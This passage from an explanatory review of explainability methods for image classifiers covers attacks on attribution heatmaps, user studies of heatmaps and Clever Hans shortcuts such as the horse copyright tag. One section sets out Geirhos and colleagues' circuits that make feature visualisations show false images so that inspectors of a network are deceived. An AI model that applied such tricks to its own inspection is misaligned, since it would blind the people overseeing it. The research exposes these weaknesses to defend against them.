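| Gradient | 3, 1 | 11, −3 |
| Gradient times input | 1.497, 1.0 | 5.511, −3.0 |
| Integrated gradients from black | 1.497, 1.0 | 5.511, −3.0 |
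| LRP with α = 1 | 1.497, 1.0 | 1.511, 1.0 |

The score rises by less than 1%, but in two of the attribution methods the right pixel changes from evidence for the car to evidence against it. The LRP attribution with α = 1 barely changes because B's contribution to the score is still tiny.

Deep networks have many such switching points close together. Dombrowski and colleagues describe them as sharp bends in the surface formed by all images with the same score. For a network with softplus in place of ReLU, they prove that the direction of the gradient cannot change by more than

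β × C × (distance travelled along the surface)

where C depends on the weights and β is the sharpness of the softplus bend. A ReLU corresponds to an infinitely sharp bend, so the limit disappears.

The theorem covers only the gradient, but in the experiments the attack also worked against LRP with only positive contributions above the first layer. Its stability in the two-pixel network evidently does not carry over to VGG-16. Each pixel's share provably stays between zero and the whole score, but the attack can still move relevance from one pixel to another within those limits. LRP can thus be insensitive to the later weights and still respond strongly to small changes in the photograph.

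A manipulated gradient may still be correct, since it gives the true slope at the altered photograph, but that slope is not a stable reason for the classification. This is a serious problem for a doctor who expects similar explanations for two scans that look the same and receive the same diagnosis.

Computing the explanation with softplus instead of ReLU, using a β of about 1, largely restored the original heatmaps. It also made new attacks harder, even when the attacker knew about the defence. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes. However, the softplus heatmap is computed from a smoother network than the one that classified the photograph, so it could be less faithful to the original network even though it is more stable.

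Random changes give a different picture from deliberate attacks. Zimmermann and Loho altered each photograph slightly in 25 random ways and recorded the largest change in its heatmap, with lower values meaning greater stability:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (VGG16), Grad-CAM (ResNet18) | 0.401 | 0.131 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.519 | 0.521 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.571 | 0.459 |
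| Integrated gradients | 1.069 | 0.994 |

LRP and guided backpropagation were about twice as stable as integrated gradients under random noise, but Dombrowski and colleagues could manipulate the heatmaps of all three. Stability under random noise is therefore little evidence of protection from an attacker. The certificates of Anani and colleagues do offer protection from attackers, up to a certain size of change.

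### Misleading ideal images

Activation maximisation can be manipulated because networks can easily distinguish its images from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used this difference to build networks that classified photographs normally but made activation maximisation produce misleading images.

In one example, they took a neuron that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small detector E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced by activation maximisation. Their circuit then works as follows, with k as a very large number:

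B = ReLU(doughnut − k × E)

C = ReLU(feather − k × (1 − E))

new neuron = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new neuron behaves like the feather neuron. For a synthetic image, C is zero and the new neuron behaves like the doughnut neuron. Activation maximisation would therefore produce an image of a doughnut, although the new neuron responds only to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every class neuron of Inception-V1, another convolutional network. They could rearrange the ideal images among the classes or replace them with a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector was right 99.49% of the time.

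In another version, which needed no detector, Geirhos and colleagues added neurons that respond only above the range of activations seen in photographs. This works because images from activation maximisation usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does. The added neurons made all 512 such images for one layer of ResNet-50 look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

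These networks show that someone with access to the weights could deceive an inspector who relied on ideal images. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared its activity on a class's ideal image with its activity on photographs of that class. On their similarity scale, 1 is the typical value for two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

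The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for an ideal cat differed from those for a photographed cat about as much as the activations for a pizza or an aeroplane would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference would be expected in the earliest layers, because synthetic images have unusual colours and textures, but it persisted in layers that respond to parts of objects.

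Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes photographs. Their result is good evidence against relying on the images alone to explain this processing, but they tested only the class neurons of one network and one common way of producing the images. A stronger prior, such as the generator of Nguyen and colleagues, might produce images that activate the network more as photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues stress, however, that passing their test would not prove an image trustworthy.

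They also prove that knowing the highest and lowest points of a function reveals little about the values in between. For example, two networks could give these scores for pixels a and b between 0 and 1:

Network 1: 0.9a + 0.1b

Network 2: 0.1a + 0.9b

Two networks can have the same ideal image, with two white pixels and a score of 1, and the same lowest-scoring image, with two black pixels and a score of 0. But if only pixel a is white, the first network gives a score of 0.9 and the second gives 0.1, so the ideal image cannot show which pixel matters more.

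The theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the highest and lowest points can guarantee a better prediction than guessing the midpoint of their scores. Like the impossibility theorems for heatmaps, this describes the worst case, and trained networks may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using ideal images to form hypotheses about a neuron, then checking them against photographs and other methods. A photograph of a feather would show that the doughnut image is false, because the neuron would still activate strongly.

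## Studies with people and findings in real classifiers

People can often predict a classifier's answers or spot its mistakes fairly well from the image alone. A study of whether explanations help therefore needs a control group that sees no explanation.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested LRP heatmaps on 64 people with a technical background. Participants had to predict whether a VGG16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's answers to them, half of which were wrong. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph whose result they had to predict.

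Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, this is an average gain of less than one correct prediction per person. The network had reported the animal in ten of the photographs, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants couldn't have known this, but they evidently learned little about the network from the examples, with or without heatmaps.

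Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes, where an explanation would have been most useful. Across all groups, they predicted 79% of its correct detections, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of the animals it missed. The heatmaps did affect what participants noticed. With heatmaps, 84% of the features they thought the network used were things a heatmap can point to, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% without. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may distract people from properties of the whole image, such as contrast and lighting.

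A larger study found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and gave them one of three tasks:

- The first used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background.
- The second used a classifier for leaves from two plant families that people could not separate by shape.
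- The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with other photographs. Heatmaps appeared only during the study phase, so they could not give away the answers. One control group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of visually striking regions, which a program had computed without using the classifier. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps:

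| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. The unrelated maps did not help, which suggests that the gain did not come merely from giving people something extra to look at. But no method was best on every task. The saliency map was among the least useful for huskies and wolves, yet tied for first place on the leaves. None of the methods helped significantly with the foxes.

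Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. Someone who sees a highlight on the snow behind a wolf can easily guess the rule, but a highlight on a fox's ear does not show whether the network responds to the ear's shape, colour or texture. They support this with their finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, other differences could also account for the result, such as the unusually simple rule that the husky classifier followed.

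### Spotting a classifier's mistakes

People often want to know whether a classifier's answer is right, which is a different task from predicting that answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34. Half of the experiment used ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the other half used photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the photographs contained adversarial perturbations.

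Every participant saw the network's label and its confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a mask from the fixed-area method of Fong and colleagues, or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. A further group saw heatmaps from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object and never uses the ResNet-34. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions:

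| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Fixed-area mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap, but it was significantly higher with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. On the dog photographs, the masks and the similar photographs each made people significantly less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels for the altered dog photographs. A heatmap would mark a large part of the dog's body without identifying any feature of the breed, and the similar photographs often showed a breed that looked almost the same.

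The results for unaltered photographs were more favourable. Nguyen and colleagues weighted easy and hard cases by how often they normally occur, then compared people's accuracy with that of a simple rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence. On ImageNet, the rule scored 80.8%, people who saw only the confidence scored 84.8%, and people with heatmaps scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the rule. On the dog photographs, the rule scored 81.1%, people with heatmaps scored lower than that, and people shown similar photographs scored 82.9%.

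Machine-learning researchers also did worse with heatmaps than with photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM made 68.0% of their decisions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the six who saw similar photographs, although groups this small give only a rough indication. The study provides little evidence about other heatmap methods. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot because their heatmaps were too noisy to be useful, and they did not test LRP.

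### Why useful and faithful are different

The program that highlights prominent objects cannot be faithful to the ResNet-34, because it does not use that network. Yet its heatmaps, like Grad-CAM's, helped people with unaltered ImageNet photographs. Pointing someone towards the main object may be enough to help them check a label. Conversely, Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's weights would be entirely faithful but of no use to most people.

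People's opinions of a heatmap cannot show whether it explains the classifier correctly, partly because people tend to trust a heatmap that highlights what they would have used themselves. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias. A better test is to have people use the explanation to predict the classifier's answers on new images, since a pleasing but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. However, a failure could be due to either the explanation or the person.

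Automatic tests have so far been poor guides to usefulness. Colin and colleagues compared deletion test results with the gains in their three tasks and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful methods had the best deletion results. They worry that focusing on faithfulness may reduce usefulness. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only six methods per task and deletion tests are imperfect measures of faithfulness.

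Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well a heatmap locates the object inside a hand-drawn box. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other comparisons. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap located the object badly, presumably because they could see the object themselves. Good localisation is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap will help people.

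### Synthetic images or photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether images from activation maximisation help people predict what activates a network's feature maps. Participants saw images that strongly activated one feature map of Inception V1, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Some of the example images were synthetic, made with the method of Olah and others, and some were photographs from ImageNet.

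In the first experiment, with ten people, participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 people, photographs had the same advantage among experts and beginners. When participants saw only one example, their accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

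Synthetic images are therefore informative, but searching existing photographs is simpler and worked better. The task may have favoured photographs somewhat, because the examples came from the same collection as the test pictures. Borowski and colleagues argue for testing with photographs because people want to understand how networks respond to natural images. They also made the task easy by choosing test photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations, so both percentages are closer to an upper limit than to everyday performance.

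*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested the claim that synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation better than photographs do. People had to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a neuron's activation. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% of the time with no images. Other kinds of example image worked about as well as synthetic ones, so the claimed advantage did not appear, even when experts were tested.

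*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks and found that they were no easier to interpret when they were larger or trained on more data. The latest networks even seemed harder to interpret than older ones. All these experiments concern neurons or feature maps inside a network, so they don't directly show whether an ideal image of a whole class helps someone predict the final classification.

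### When explanations disagree

Someone who runs several methods on the same prediction may have to choose between conflicting heatmaps. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

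The interviewees rarely compared the attribution values themselves, since different methods use different scales. They looked at which features came first, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. For example, suppose one heatmap ranks a wheel first, a window second and the road third, and treats the road as evidence against "car". Another ranks the wheel first, the road second and the window third, and treats all three as evidence for "car". The measures give:

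| Measure | What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The features in the top three | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Each feature's position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Each feature's sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Both position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | The order within each pair | 2 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | The order as a whole | 0.5 |

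Two explanations can therefore agree completely on one measure and mostly disagree on another. Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of a ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs and found a rank correlation of only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, with similarly strong disagreement between the other gradient-based methods. LIME and KernelSHAP, which gave values to whole regions instead of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Using regions may explain some of this difference, because adding up noisy pixel values can cancel much of the noise. But LIME and KernelSHAP also work in similar ways, and the experiment did not compare the gradient-based methods on the same regions.

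The pattern was clearer in data with seven features describing criminal defendants. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This fits the work of Han and colleagues on local approximations, since the first pair gives slopes and the second pair multiplies by the input. It would therefore be a mistake to treat either pair as better than the other.

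In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for predictions about the defendants. When these practitioners saw a disagreement, they often picked one explanation. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about as many appealed to intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because a faithful explanation of a biased model may look wrong. One participant recognised this and suggested that an explanation based only on age and race could be a sign of biased data.

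Of the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements at work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues conclude that practitioners lack a principled approach. Their headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or had no solution, is only a rough estimate because it comes from these 14 people. The experiments also left out LRP and mask optimisation.

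*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing how a model is trained so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This could make the explanations less confusing for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The new training also produces a different model, so it does not show which explanation of the original model was faithful.

### The horse classifier

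The best-known discovery made with a heatmap is that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. Researchers call such behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on photographs from Pascal VOC. The Fisher vector classifier is an older type that measures the edges in many small patches, summarises how these patches differ from typical ones, and applies a linear classifier to the summary. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. On sheep, the network was far ahead, with 74.0% against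 49.6%. Judged by these scores alone, the older classifier seemed to have learned to recognise horses well.

Bach and colleagues extended LRP to Fisher vectors and computed heatmaps for both classifiers. The network's relevance fell on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell in the bottom left corner of the photograph, where they then found a copyright tag. Heatmaps averaged over many horse photographs highlighted the same corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which apparently nobody had noticed in years of using the collection as a benchmark.

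Editing the pictures gave stronger evidence of the fault than the heatmaps did. Experiments by Clark and colleagues showed that a watermark can stand out in a heatmap even when a network has not learned to use it as a clue, so the heatmaps alone would not have proved the fault. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that when they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the animal, while the network's answer barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier reported a horse. These edits show that the tag caused the classifier's answer, and this evidence does not depend on LRP.

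The same comparison showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them. In a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat", whereas the network still found evidence for "boat" in the wreck's outline.

Other methods might also have found the tag, but neither paper tried them on this classifier. Occlusion or a mask search would probably have worked, because removing one small region was enough to change the answer. Grad-CAM could not have run in its usual form, since a Fisher vector classifier has no convolutional layers. A saliency map's result is harder to predict. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis only on networks that played the video game Breakout. LRP gave increasing relevance to a tunnel that the network had learned to dig through a wall of bricks, while the gradient maps did not respond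 to it. This result supports LRP for that game but does not show that gradients would have missed a copyright tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the tag would probably not have been found without methods such as LRP. That seems too strong, since anyone who sorted the horse photographs or covered their corners could have found it. But nobody had done so, and the heatmaps gave researchers a reason to look at the corners.

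### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People can overlook signs of a shortcut in heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with "aeroplane". They then developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which automatically sorts the heatmaps of a whole class. It shrinks each heatmap to a small grid, links it to the most similar ones, and looks for groups with few links between them. A person then examines a handful of groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

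SpRAy found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horses. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a new fault in how the neural network classified aeroplanes. The network required square pictures, so a program had filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added strips of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use. Filling the space differently strongly affected the network's output.

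SpRAy still relies on a person to recognise that a group is suspicious. It should also work best for shortcuts that appear in similar places in many photographs, as the tag and the blue strips did. A slight colour change across the whole photograph might not produce a distinct group.

These successes do not show how often heatmaps fail. Suppose 10 of 100 classifiers rely on a shortcut, and heatmaps reveal four of these but wrongly suggest a shortcut in nine of the other 90. Researchers might publish the four discoveries, each confirmed by editing photographs, without reporting the six misses or the nine false alarms. To estimate how often these errors occur, researchers need classifiers whose shortcuts they know but the people using the heatmaps do not.

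*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo and others, 2022) created this situation by training networks that demonstrably relied on planted signals. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially for signals that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a signal when it did not. The planted signals may differ from those in real data, but a copyright tag is an easier case because it is small, has sharp edges and usually sits in the same corner.

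Shortcuts can also arise before anyone trains a classifier. Many current systems start with a model trained to represent images without class labels, then add a small classifier for a particular task. Kauffmann and others (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, used extensions of LRP to examine such models. They found shortcuts in models for medical images and industrial inspection, and showed that performance dropped when the data changed in plausible ways. One inspection model depended on pixel-level detail, so it missed more defects when the images were resized by a different method. A shortcut in a shared model can affect every classifier built on it, even if the data for the final task contain no misleading tags.

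### Heatmaps and radiologists

In medicine, heatmaps are often used to show doctors where a classifier has found a disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and others, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. It also measured how well other radiologists matched these outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located disease significantly less well than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small areas and complicated shapes, and Grad-CAM did better when the classifier was more confident.

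These are good reasons not to use such a heatmap as a substitute for a radiologist's outline, but they do not show that the heatmaps misrepresented the classifier. A heatmap may differ from the outline because Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to trace a small lesion that the network relies on. It may also differ because the classifier is flawed and uses evidence outside the outline, such as a tube that doctors insert only after diagnosing the disease. Removing the tube from the image and measuring the change in score would help to tell these cases apart, as removing the copyright tag did for the horse classifier.
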